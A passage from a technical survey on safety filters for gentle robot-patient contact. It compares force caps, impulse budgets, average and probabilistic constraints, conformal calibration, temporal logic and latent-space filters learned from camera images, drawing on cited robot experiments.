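where $m$ is the object's mass, $g$ is 9.8 m/s² and $\mu_f$ is the coefficient of friction. With $\mu_f = 0.5$, an egg of 60 g needs about 0.6 N from each finger, and a full mug of 500 g needs 4.9 N. If the mug is wet and $\mu_f$ falls to 0.2, it needs 12 N. A cap of 3 N might suit the egg, but the robot would drop the mug and spill hot coffee over the person it was supposed to treat gently.

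The right force to use on a person depends on who they are and what they want. Someone with a sore arm may wince at 5 N but ask for a much firmer touch during a massage a week later. The arm's stiffness and mass are the same on both days, so the robot cannot determine which cap to use by measuring force or energy.

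## Guarantees for preferences that come in degrees

Suppose the arm has handed over the cup and now steadies the patient's forearm while they drink. The designer measures gentleness by contact force. The patient prefers less force, but there is no threshold at which handling stops being gentle. A safety proof shows that the robot never leaves a specified set of states, and ranking states by contact force doesn't by itself specify which states belong in that set.

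A ranking does support another kind of theorem, which shows that no available behaviour ranks higher than the chosen one. The result of Oh and colleagues on learning behind a perfect filter is of this kind. It bounds how far a policy falls short of the best safe one. But the best available behaviour may still be unpleasant for the patient. If the robot can steady a heavy forearm only by pressing with 40 N, the optimal policy presses with 40 N. To guarantee anything about the force itself, the designer has to replace the preference with a different requirement, and every replacement loses part of the original preference.

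### A threshold

The designer can cap the force at 5 N. If the hand is padded and moves slowly, a filter can enforce the cap much as it did for the soft robots in the previous section. The guarantee is then as strong as for any other hard constraint.

Like any threshold, the cap treats all forces below it as equally acceptable. Adding lower caps restores some of the preference for smaller forces. The filter can strictly enforce the 5 N cap, then try to keep the force below 4, 3, 2 and 1 N in turn, as far as the task allows. As the steps get finer, this approaches ordinary minimisation of the force, but only the 5 N cap is proven to hold.

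### A budget over time

The cap is also the same however long the contact lasts. The patient may not mind 5 N for a moment but may mind it for a minute. The designer can therefore limit the impulse, which is the force added up over time, to 10 N·s per contact. Pressing at 5 N reaches this limit in 2 seconds.

The force sensor reads 5 N both after 0.1 seconds and after 1.9 seconds, so the filter can no longer judge a command from the force alone. It needs the remaining budget $z$ as an extra part of the state. The budget starts at 10 N·s and falls at the rate

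$$\dot z = -F.$$

The limit on the whole contact is now an ordinary constraint on the state, $z \geq 0$. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that a learned policy needs no other memory of the past once the state includes the remaining budget. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) applies the same method with standard learning algorithms. In theory, exceeding the budget carries an infinite penalty, which forces the policy to stay within the budget with probability one. In practice, the penalty is a large finite number, so the guarantee is approximate. Since the budget only sets the starting value of $z$, one policy can work for several budgets.

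A budget that still has something left isn't necessarily safe, for the same reason that a hand not yet in collision isn't. Suppose the robot must reduce its force no faster than $r = 10$ N/s, because the forearm would drop if it let go suddenly. Letting go from a force $F$ takes $F/r$ seconds and uses a further $F^2/(2r)$ of the budget. The safe set is therefore

$$z \geq \frac{F^2}{2r}.$$

This is the stopping-distance formula, with the budget in place of the gap and the force in place of the speed. From 5 N, letting go costs 1.25 N·s, so the robot must start after 1.75 seconds. From 10 N it costs 5 N·s, half of the whole budget. (Something else, such as an armrest, must then support the forearm.)

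In *Navigating the Noise*, Seidu and Tron (2024) built a barrier filter for such a running total. Their example is a drone whose accumulated noise must not exceed a set limit at any point on a building. How fast the total grows depends on the drone's position and not directly on its command, so the filter must apply the barrier condition twice, even if the drone takes speed commands. Keeping a separate total for every point on a wall is impossible, so the method keeps one total per wall and always adds the noise at the currently loudest point. This total never underestimates the true maximum. In a simulation with one building, the drone stayed within the noise limit.

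The same shortcut would work for a forearm, but it would be conservative. If the robot presses five different places with 5 N for one second each, each place receives only 5 N·s, but the single total reaches 25 N·s.

A budget also permits short, violent contacts. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) notes that a limit on the cumulative effect of disturbances allows brief peaks that a limit at each moment would forbid. Similarly, a 100 N force lasting 0.05 seconds uses only half of the patient's 10 N·s. Zhang and colleagues therefore define contact safety through limits on the force, its rate of change and the impulse together.

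In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025) instead set a budget for the time a system spends beyond a soft limit. They distinguish constraints that engineers soften only to keep a solver working from constraints that are soft by nature, such as passenger comfort. They add a state that counts down the remaining time whenever the system is outside the soft limit. They then compute every starting state from which the system can reach its goal despite the worst disturbance, without breaking a hard constraint or exceeding the time budget. A single computation covers all budgets and gives the smallest one each starting state needs. They tested the method in simulated aircraft landings and emergency descents in wind. The extra state takes up one of the roughly six dimensions that grid methods can handle.

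Limiting only the time the arm spends above a preferred speed can favor less gentle motion. Suppose the arm must cover 0.6 m in 1.5 seconds, the patient prefers at most 0.3 m/s, and the hard limit is 1 m/s. A steady 0.4 m/s would exceed the preferred speed for the whole 1.5 seconds. Ignoring acceleration, the arm spends the least time above 0.3 m/s, about 0.21 seconds, if it moves at 1 m/s during that time and at 0.3 m/s otherwise. A filter that allows 0.25 seconds above the preferred speed would therefore reject the steady motion but permit the one that reaches 1 m/s.

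The three limits considered so far disagree about simple contacts:

| Contact | At most 5 N | At most 10 N·s | At most 2 s above 5 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 N for 60 s | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 6 N for 1.5 s | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| 20 N for 1 s | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 100 N for 0.05 s | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

A budget that only shrinks eventually stops the robot from touching anyone, so the designer has to decide when it refills. The energy tanks in the previous section refill during operation. In *Interaction Dynamics MPC for Knee Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* (2026), corrective torque that pushes the leg along drains the tank. When the correction absorbs energy from the motion, 80% of that energy goes back into the tank, up to a maximum. If a command would use more energy than the tank holds, the controller scales it down to use exactly what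 is left. In a stress test with a depleted tank, the energy stayed non-negative, as the design guarantees, but this took 2,441 interventions, and the typical tracking error rose to about 21 degrees. The guarantee covers only the corrective torque, not the whole exoskeleton with a person in it. Some designs described by Zanella and colleagues add a "power valve" to the tank to slow the release of energy as well.

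### An average

Budgets are harder to enforce when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose letting go usually uses 1 N·s of the budget, but one time in ten a finger catches in the patient's sleeve and letting go uses 6 N·s. The expected use is 1.5 N·s. If 2 N·s remain and the filter compares that amount with the expected use, it permits the contact, and the robot exceeds its budget one time in ten.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, start from a rule of this type. Their method removes every action whose lowest possible expected future cost exceeds the remaining budget. When nothing is random, this keeps each run within the budget. For random environments, they prove that the robot always has a permitted action if the method adjusts the budget based on what has happened. In the example, the budget rises to 6.5 N·s if the finger catches and falls to 1.5 N·s if it doesn't.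 The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is still 2 N·s, and the guarantee applies only to this average.

Most research on safe reinforcement learning makes the same kind of promise. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the next state depends partly on chance. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c(x_k,u_k)\Big] \leq d,$$

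where $c$ is the cost of each step and $d$ the allowance. Schoellig and colleagues describe this as giving up strict invariance in exchange for guarantees about averages or probabilities.

A guaranteed average of 2 N per contact gives each patient little protection. A robot would still meet the guarantee if it touched 49 people with almost no force and pressed the fiftieth with 100 N. An average suits quantities that can offset each other, such as the robot's electricity use, but touching 49 people lightly does not help the fiftieth.

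Large deviations also occur in experiments where the average is acceptable. On PointButton1, one of 38 simulated benchmark tasks, Brahmanage and Kumar's method had an average cost of 0.79 times the limit, with a reported spread of ±2.10. Costs cannot be negative, so some results must have been well above the limit. The method's average cost was still within the limit on all three groups of tasks, as intended.

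Many learning methods discount the future, giving later steps less weight in the average. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, point out that a limit on the discounted average need not limit the long-run average. With a discount of 1% per step, a robot that touches nobody for 500 steps and then presses on someone with 100 N forever has a discounted average force of only 0.66 N, but a long-run average of 100 N.

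Yu and colleagues' algorithm keeps a running total of violations as an extra state and learns while it operates. The total excess grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average excess per step tends to zero even though the total can keep growing. Mild steps also offset harsh ones in the total.

A designer can instead limit the average over the worst cases, a measure called conditional value at risk. If the worst 2% of contacts may average at most 5 N, the robot can no longer press with 100 N in one contact out of fifty. It can still do so in one contact out of a thousand, if the other 19 contacts in the worst 2% involve no force.

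### A probability

A chance constraint limits how often the robot may exceed a threshold, for example by requiring that the force stay below 5 N with a probability of 99%. As Hsu and colleagues note, some methods impose this on a whole run and others on each time step. The difference is large. If the risk is 1% at each step and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation in 100 steps is

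$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

At 100 control cycles per second, that is one second of contact.

Risks at successive steps are rarely independent. If the only danger is that the patient has an undetected bruise, the same 1% of patients are at risk at every step, and the risk for the whole second is also 1%. If instead each step's violations happen to different patients, every patient suffers one within the second. A limit of 1% per step allows both cases. To guarantee 1% for the whole second without knowing how the risks are related, the designer has to divide it among the 100 steps, which leaves 0.01% for each. For an hour of contact, the limit per step falls to about 3 in 100 million.

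The constraint also treats every violation alike, so 5.1 N and 100 N use up the same 1%.

### A limit calibrated on data

Conformal prediction, mentioned earlier as a check on learned filters, can set the limit from recorded data. Suppose the designer records the highest force in each of 99 handovers and takes the 95th smallest value, say 4.2 N, as the limit. The force in the next handover then stays at or below 4.2 N with a probability of at least 95%.

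The proof is short. It assumes that the 100 handovers, including the next one, are exchangeable, which means that any order of them is equally likely. The next one is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 95 of them its force is no higher than that of the 95th recorded value. Nothing else about the robot or the patients matters. In general, with $n$ recordings and an accepted risk of $\alpha$, the designer takes the value in place

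$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This requires $\alpha \geq 1/(n+1)$, so a promise of 99.9% needs at least 999 recordings. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) certifies learned filters in this way, with the worst safety margin of each run as the recorded value.

This method suits a preference better than the previous ones because nobody has to decide in advance how much force still counts as gentle. The designer chooses only a measure and a probability, and the force comes from the data. The method does not determine whether 4.2 N is acceptable.

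The 95% guarantee is an average over everyone the robot might serve. Suppose one patient in ten has a stiff arm that the robot has to press harder. The guarantee still holds if the robot stays within 4.2 N for all the other patients but for only half of those with stiff arms, since 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) states the same limitation for its predictions of moving objects, whose guarantee does not apply to any particular scene. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) explains that a useful guarantee for each individual input is impossible with finite data, so it divides the inputs into groups and calibrates each group separately. Patients with stiff arms would then get their own limit, but the designer would need at least 19 recordings of them for a 95% guarantee.

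The guarantee also averages over possible sets of recordings. Binny and Dixit (2025) point out in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that it would strictly require fresh recordings for every new prediction, whereas designers usually reuse one set. An unlucky set gives a limit that is too low. With 99 recordings and a nominal 95%, there is a 10% chance that the true figure is below about 92%. They use a version of the guarantee that accounts for this risk.

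Robots often use conformal prediction to forecast movement, such as where a person's hand will be at each of the next 20 time steps. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) calibrates each step separately and notes that a guarantee for all $N$ steps together requires a risk of $\alpha/N$ at each, which makes the safety margins larger. For 20 steps and a total risk of 5%, each step gets 0.25% and needs at least 399 recordings. If the designer instead calibrates on the largest error over the whole forecast, the risk doesn't need to be divided. Large margins may leave the robot with no permitted plan. The robot in *CoCoNav* (2026) brakes if neither its intended plan nor its backup plan passes the check.

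### When the filter changes what people do

Exchangeability fails if people behave differently once the filter is on. Suppose the designer records handovers without a filter, calculates a safety distance from them and then switches on a filter that keeps this distance. The robot's hand now stops further away, so patients lean forward to reach the cup. They never did this in the recordings, so the calculated distance may be too small.

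Binny and Dixit recalibrate the distance repeatedly. The robot operates with the new distance, the designer records how other agents respond, and the method calculates the next distance from these recordings. Binny and Dixit prove that the process settles if any change in the distance leads to a smaller change in the next one. In simulations with two and three interacting agents, success rates were up to 9.6% higher than with other conformal methods.

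The proof doesn't cover people who respond more strongly than that. If patients lean in two centimetres further for every extra centimetre of distance, the distance can grow from one round to the next.

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) seek a guarantee that holds in every round, including those before the process settles. They calculate how much a change in the robot's plan could alter the other party's movement, and add that amount to the safety distance. If the new plan can shift the patient's hand by at most 2 cm, the robot keeps 2 cm more distance. The method needs a starting distance known to be safe and a bound on how strongly people react. Such a bound may be plausible for a pedestrian who adjusts their pace to a car, but a patient who flinches when the robot speeds up slightly may exceed it.

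The simplest precaution is to make the recordings with the filter on. The guarantee then applies to the robot as patients will encounter it, until someone changes the filter or patients get used to the robot.

### Order and timing

A gentle handover also depends on the order of events. If the robot lets go before the patient has a firm hold, it exerts very little force, but the tea spills into the patient's lap.

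Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. It combines conditions on measured quantities with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", which can each have a time limit. Besides being true or false, a formula has a robustness score, which is positive if the robot meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. The score for "always" is the lowest score over the period, the score for "eventually" is the highest, and the score for "and" is the lower of the two scores it combines.

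Consider the requirement that for the next 3 seconds the force $F$ on the patient stays at or below 5 N, and that the patient's grip $G$ on the cup reaches 3 N at some point in that time. Its score is

$$\rho = \min\Big\{ \min_{0 \leq t \leq 3} \big(5 - F(t)\big),\ \max_{0 \leq t \leq 3} \big(G(t) - 3\big) \Big\}.$$

If the force peaks at 4.8 N and the grip reaches 5 N, the score is 0.2, the smaller of 0.2 and 2. If the force peaks at 2 N instead, the score rises to 2. The designer can also specify the order of events by requiring the robot to hold the cup with at least 5 N *until* the patient's grip reaches 3 N. A robot that lets go early then gets a negative score, however lightly it touched the patient.

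For the simplest formula, "always outside the failure set", the score is the worst margin during the run. The safety value function gives the best guaranteed value of this score, so the hard constraints of the earlier sections are a special case.

Some timed requirements also fit into a barrier filter. To bring the hand within 2 cm of the handover point in 3 seconds, the designer can require its distance from that point to stay below a bound that starts at 0.5 m and shrinks by 16 cm per second. The safe set then shrinks over time, and the barrier condition accounts for this. Seidu and Tron mention planners that combine temporal logic with such time-varying barriers. Kushwaha and Biron describe a method that automatically turns a temporal-logic formula into a filter for a learning robot, but it needs some prior knowledge of how the robot behaves.

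The score comes in degrees, but it is a limited way to express a preference. It ranks handovers only by their worst moment, so one with a brief touch at 4.8 N and another with 4.8 N throughout both score 0.2. If the formula mixes quantities, such as a force in newtons and a distance in centimetres, the designer has to decide how many centimetres are worth one newton, and a different answer can reverse the ranking. A filter can also guarantee only that the score stays above some number, which is again a threshold.

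### Gentleness behind a hard filter

The designer can also leave gentleness to the nominal controller as a soft preference and have the filter enforce the hard constraints. In the ideal case of a perfect filter, this division loses no performance, as the first section explained. The hard guarantee holds even if the controller's estimate of gentleness is badly wrong.

The preference loses its influence when the filter overrides the controller. Suppose a gentle controller plans to stop the hand from 1 m/s over 0.5 m, which takes a steady deceleration of 1 m/s² and tilts the coffee's surface by about 6 degrees. The patient then leans forward until the gap is 0.25 m, while the hand is still moving at nearly 1 m/s. The filter has to brake at almost 2 m/s², which tilts the surface by about 11 degrees.

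When several commands are safe, the designer can have the filter pick the gentlest one instead of the one nearest to the controller's proposal. The designer can also have the filter intervene earlier, while more commands are still safe. At the edge of the maximal safe set, however, full braking is the arm's only safe command.

The designer can still make a statistical promise about overrides. If calibration shows that the filter intervenes in at most 2% of handovers, the robot follows the gentle controller's commands from start to finish in at least 98%. How gentle those handovers are depends on the controller. The rest probably include handovers in which a patient moves unexpectedly and would most like the robot to be gentle.

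### Why preferences resist proof

Part of the difficulty is that the usual safety proof needs a set of states, while a preference gives only a ranking. Once somebody has chosen a threshold, a budget, a probability or a formula, engineers can resolve this difficulty mathematically. They can also calculate in advance what each choice permits, such as the 100 N blow within an impulse budget, but they cannot calculate which choice comes closest to what the patient meant.

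The robot also has no sensor for what the patient cares about. Zhang and colleagues list reliable sensing or estimation of contact forces among the conditions for limiting them, and pain and fright are harder to measure than force. A network could estimate discomfort from a patient's face, and conformal prediction could bound its error, but only with recordings in which patients reported how they felt. For a patient who cannot speak, there may be no such recordings, and recordings of other people may not be exchangeable with that patient's data. Learning what a particular person prefers, which a later section covers, is one way to collect such data.

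The last difficulty is that people disagree, which even a perfect sensor would not resolve. Zhang and colleagues note that even "safety" means different things to different stakeholders. A robot that serves one person at a time can keep separate limits for each. But a handover may concern two people at once, such as the patient with a tremor and the hurried nurse from the first section. The robot can discard any movement that both rank below another available one, such as a slow handover that also spills the tea. But the patient and the nurse rank the three handover speeds in opposite orders, so this test discards none of them, and someone has to decide which of the two sets the speed.

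## Limits learned from images

Spilled tea is easier to recognise than rough handling, since anyone can see tea on the patient's blanket in a photograph. But none of the filters described so far could prevent a spill directly, because they need a margin function and nobody has a usable formula for how close a cup is to spilling. The formula would have to include how full the cup is, how the tea sloshes and how the patient's fingers tilt the rim. The arm's gap $p$ and speed $v$ include none of these.

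Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learn the limit from labelled images instead, in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. Their latent safety filter uses recordings of a robot at work to predict what each command will do, and human labels to mark which results count as failures.

### From images to a safety value

The filter relies on a world model, a neural network that predicts how the robot and its surroundings will change. An encoder compresses the camera images and the robot's position readings into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$. A transition model predicts the next latent state $z'$ from $z$ and the command $u$. Training requires recordings of images and commands, but no labels or equations of motion.

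People then label recorded images as failed or not failed. A classifier $\ell$ learns to give failed images a negative score and all others a positive one. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max\{0,\ \delta - \ell(z)\} + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{failed}} \max\{0,\ \delta + \ell(z)\},$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number. A safe image stops adding to this sum once its score reaches $\delta$, and a failed one once its score falls to $-\delta$.

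The score takes the place of the margin function. But the classifier recognises only spills that have already happened, and a jerk of the cup can make a spill certain before any tea leaves it. To find such states, Nakamura and colleagues apply the reachability recursion inside the world model:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

The latent state has far too many dimensions for computing $V$ on a grid. It had 544 in one simulation and almost 100,000 on a real arm. Reinforcement learning instead approximates $V$ and finds a fallback policy at the same time by trying out commands in the world model, so this step requires no more spills by the real robot.

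The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the outcomes that the world model predicts, whereas the original recursion took the worst disturbance. Even an exact solution could therefore accept a command that usually works and occasionally causes a spill. (The world model on the real arm predicts a single outcome, so there is nothing to average.)

During operation, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed command would lead to. If the value of that state is not above a small threshold, the filter switches to the fallback policy.

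### Tests on a car, some blocks and a bag of sweets

The simplest test, which has a known answer, uses a simulated car that drives at a constant 1 m/s, turns at up to 1.25 radians per second and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The car's tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 m, so if it is heading for the middle of the obstacle, it has to start turning at least 0.52 m before the edge.

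A grid method can solve this problem almost exactly. Nakamura and colleagues picked 250 starting states from which the grid solution avoids the obstacle, and let the learned fallback policies drive. The policy that used camera images and the car's heading avoided the obstacle in 240 cases, and a policy trained in the same way on the car's true position did so in 246. The image-based filter wrongly classified 2.1% of all states as unsafe and 0.3% as safe, so most of its errors were cautious.

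In a harder simulation, an arm had to lift a green block out of a narrow gap between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, a rule that a minimum distance cannot express. In one run where the arm knocked them over, the value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier gave a negative score only at step 28, when they had fallen.

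The comparison included a controller with only a reward penalty for toppled blocks, and a filter that rejects any command whose estimated average risk of failure exceeds a threshold. Each row covers 50 runs.

| Method | Lifted the green block safely | Toppled a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only, no filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Average-risk filter, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
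| Average-risk filter, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced failed runs from 18 to 10, though chance may account for part of the difference. Its advantage over the stricter average-risk filter is clearer, because that filter prevented about as many failures but left the task unfinished in 35 of 50 runs.

A real seven-joint arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,000 recordings of random arm movements, 150 demonstrations in which the sweets stayed in the bag, and 150 in which they spilled. The team labelled the images by hand. When an operator steered the arm, the filter blocked a sharp lift by the closed end of the bag and slowed side-to-side swings. It did not intervene when the operator lifted the bag by its open end.

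The team also trained a deliberately bad controller, using demonstrations in which the bag was lifted by its closed end with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out. With an open bag, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs it spilled a single sweet, and in the other it spilled 24% of the bag. Without the filter, it often spilled around 85%. The filter did not hinder a well-trained controller, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

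With only 15 runs, the four spills are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 8% to 55%. On their project page (2025), the researchers attribute many of the remaining failures to the cameras not showing where the sweets lie inside the bag. They also show a worse spill that happened when neither camera had a view of the opening.

### Best effort in the robot's own model

Even if training found the exact solution of the recursion, the filter would guarantee only that the robot tries its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world", according to Nakamura and colleagues. The actual filter guarantees less, because the world model, the classifier and the value function all contain errors, and nobody has worked out how these errors combine. A survey of long robot tasks by Kim, Park and colleagues separates formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence.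 By that division, the four spills in 15 runs are empirical evidence, and the filter has no formal guarantee.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, describe what a proof for the real robot would require. The filter would need one margin proportional to the world model's prediction error and another for how much the true safety can differ between situations with the same latent state. Calculating either margin requires the true state, but the filter works from images because the true state isn't available.

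Gaps in the recordings can make the filter too restrictive or too permissive. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on recordings in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter was too restrictive, classifying a state as unsafe whenever only a right turn could have saved the car.

Recordings that lack failures are dangerous because a safety filter trained on them can rate unsafe actions as safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a car that must avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the recordings. When the world model predicts a drive into that region, the predicted car suddenly jumps to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions, which researchers call hallucinations, rates the drive as safe.

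Seo and colleagues respond by treating unfamiliar predictions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree on familiar situations and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If $m$ measures their disagreement, the margin becomes

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa\,(m_{\max} - m)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor and $m_{\max}$ a threshold. Since the margin is negative wherever the disagreement exceeds the threshold, the fallback policy learns to steer away from such situations before the robot reaches them.

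They tested this in 1,000 simulated runs in which an arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. Without a filter, 41% of runs failed. The ordinary latent filter lowered this to 30% and the new one to 20%. But the new filter intervened in 38% of steps instead of 7%, and left 8% of runs unfinished instead of 1%. They also used a real arm playing Jenga to replay 50 sequences of commands that had brought the tower down. The new filter prevented more collapses than the ordinary one.

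The designer sets the threshold $m_{\max}$ by conformal calibration on recordings of familiar situations. This limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but it does not limit the reverse mistake, because the designer has no examples of unfamiliar situations. Seo and colleagues add that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) propose estimating the prediction error from what the robot observes during operation and correcting the safety value accordingly.

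How unfamiliar a scene looks does not reliably predict whether the filter will work there. The Skittles filter was trained on red bags on a wooden table, but it also prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&Ms. The M&M bags are stiffer, and Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder handled the new appearance but the transition model could not predict how the bags would move.

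### What the camera or the encoder leaves out

Some failures depend on facts that an ordinary camera image doesn't contain. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter did so in all 20 trials when it had both an infrared and an ordinary camera, but failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials when it had only the ordinary camera.

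The robot doesn't necessarily need the infrared camera during operation. When the team trained a world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the ordinary camera. But it acted earlier and at less consistent temperatures. It had learned that lifting the pan helps, but it could not measure how hot the wax was.

In another experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. An ordinary camera can show a spill once it happens, but not whether the bottle is full. The camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that then caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once in 50 trials.

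Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy then calibrated both filters to let through about 12% of spills. In the new trials, both let the arm spill rice from a full bottle 14% of the time. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pouring movements and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. Calibration can compensate for a missing sensor, but only by blocking many safe movements.

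An encoder can also discard information that is visible in the image. Mootz and colleagues simulated a ball in a maze with a movable block, which was visible to the camera. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same push dangerous in one scene and harmless in the other. A filter that used the latent state of the robot's planner never distinguished the two. It refused both pushes in 484 pairs and accepted both in 116. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped. A separate encoder, trained only on the safety labels, let the filter decide correctly in 86% of pairs.

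The team calibrated every filter to accept about 2% of dangerous pushes. The filter using the planner's latent state met this target overall but accepted 15% of the pushes that were dangerous because of the block. This had little effect on the overall rate because most dangerous pushes involved the walls. The filter using the separate encoder accepted 3% of the dangerous pushes involving the block. It also refused 16% of harmless pushes instead of 30%, and with it the planner reached 72% of its reachable goals instead of 39%.

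Mootz and colleagues explain this caution with a simple bound. They group recorded pushes with similar latent states and commands into cells, and consider a filter that makes one decision per cell. To refuse every recorded hazard, this filter must also refuse every harmless push that shares a cell with one. The share of harmless pushes in such cells was 96–97% for the planner's latent state and 44–46% for the separate encoder. A filter that makes finer distinctions can refuse fewer harmless pushes, but no filter can distinguish two scenes with identical latent states. The comparison covers one simulated maze and one world model.

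### Wrong labels

Errors in the labels are hard to notice because every later step treats the labels as correct. Suppose the annotators overlook tea that runs down the outside of the cup. The classifier learns to rate it as safe, and the value function accounts only for other kinds of spill. The robot could then drip tea on the patient at each handover without the filter intervening. A test against the same annotators' labels would show no error. Conformal calibration would not help either, because it only limits how often the filter accepts labelled failures.

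Random labeling errors do less harm than systematic ones, because a classifier trained on thousands of images can average them out. Mootz and colleagues found a systematic error in their own labels, which counted a push as dangerous only if the ball touched something while braking afterwards and left out contacts during the push itself. They had already trained all their encoders and classifiers on these labels, so they calibrated and tested the filters on corrected ones. The 2% limit therefore holds for the corrected definition of danger, but a classifier trained on the wrong definition may have to reject more harmless pushes to meet it.

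### A limit given as a picture

The Skittles filter protects against one kind of failure, which its designers chose before training. But a carer may want to change the limit from day to day. For example, the robot should keep crumbs away from a patient's medicine, which may be on the left side of the table on Monday and on the right on Tuesday.

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user specify the failure with an image. The filter encodes the image as a latent state $z_c$ and treats the present state as a failure if the two are too similar:

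$$\text{sim}(z, z_c) \geq s.$$

The similarity measure replaces the classifier. During training, the team drew random images from the world model's recordings and used each as a possible $z_c$, so that one value function would learn to handle many limits. Comparing ordinary latent states worked poorly because two images can be similar in ways unrelated to the failure. The team therefore trained a small network, called a projector, to make similarity reflect how far apart the relevant objects are.

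Conformal calibration sets the threshold $s$. The user supplies pairs of images that should count as the same failure, and the method chooses $s$ so that a new pair of this kind has, say, a 90% chance of passing the similarity test. Raising that chance to 99% lowers $s$, which enlarges the failure set and makes the robot keep further away from it.

On the simulated car, Agrawal and colleagues tested 250 starting states from which the car could stay safe. AnySafe kept the car safe from 92.4% of them, compared with 90.8% for a latent filter trained for a single obstacle position. Without the projector, the figure fell to 83.6%, and the filter classified 48% of unsafe states as safe.

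The calibration also controlled how close the car came. When image pairs counted as similar within 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively. Each average exceeded the intended limit, but between 8% and 12% of the runs still entered the forbidden region.

A real robot arm swept chocolates across a table with a brush, and the user provided an image of chocolates where they should not go. The team replayed 30 sweeps towards such places, and the chocolates came closer to them than the limit allowed less than 2% of the time. Three filters trained for fixed regions did worse, even though the team always chose the one that best matched the image. When the forbidden place lay between two of these regions, none of the three detected it. In a further test with 15 sweeps per setting, the arm stopped sooner with the stricter calibration.

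The calibration guarantee covers only the similarity measure, ensuring that pairs of images pass the test at the guaranteed rate. The value function, which determines when the robot must act, has no such guarantee, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that its errors are small. AnySafe also accepts only images like those in the world model's recordings. A user can specify a new limit with one image, but only after someone has measured distances in hundreds of recordings, because the projector needs detailed labels. For the car, these labels were positions, and for the table, they were the pixel coordinates of the chocolates.

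### Correcting the command instead of replacing it

The Skittles filter and AnySafe both switch to a fallback policy. The fallback keeps the sweets in the bag, but it has no interest in picking the bag up. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replace the switch with a barrier condition. If $Q(z,u)$ is the safety value after the command $u$, the filter picks the command closest to the controller's proposal that satisfies

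$$Q(z,u) - \epsilon \ \geq\ c\,\big(V(z) - \epsilon\big), \qquad 0 \leq c < 1,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for learning errors. With $c = 0.85$, a command may use up at most 15% of the remaining margin.

This does not work well with the original value function. The classifier gives nearly the same high score to every safe image, and the score drops abruptly at the first sign of failure. A cup held upright and a cup about to spill can both score close to the maximum, so the filter cannot rank commands until it is almost too late to prevent the spill. A force limit has the same problem before contact.

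The remedy is an extra term in the classifier's training. It penalises scores that change too steeply or too slowly along a straight line between a safe and a failed latent state. The score then declines steadily on the way to failure, although people still supply only yes-or-no labels. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove that the slope of the value function is at most

$$L_\ell \cdot \max\Big\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\},$$

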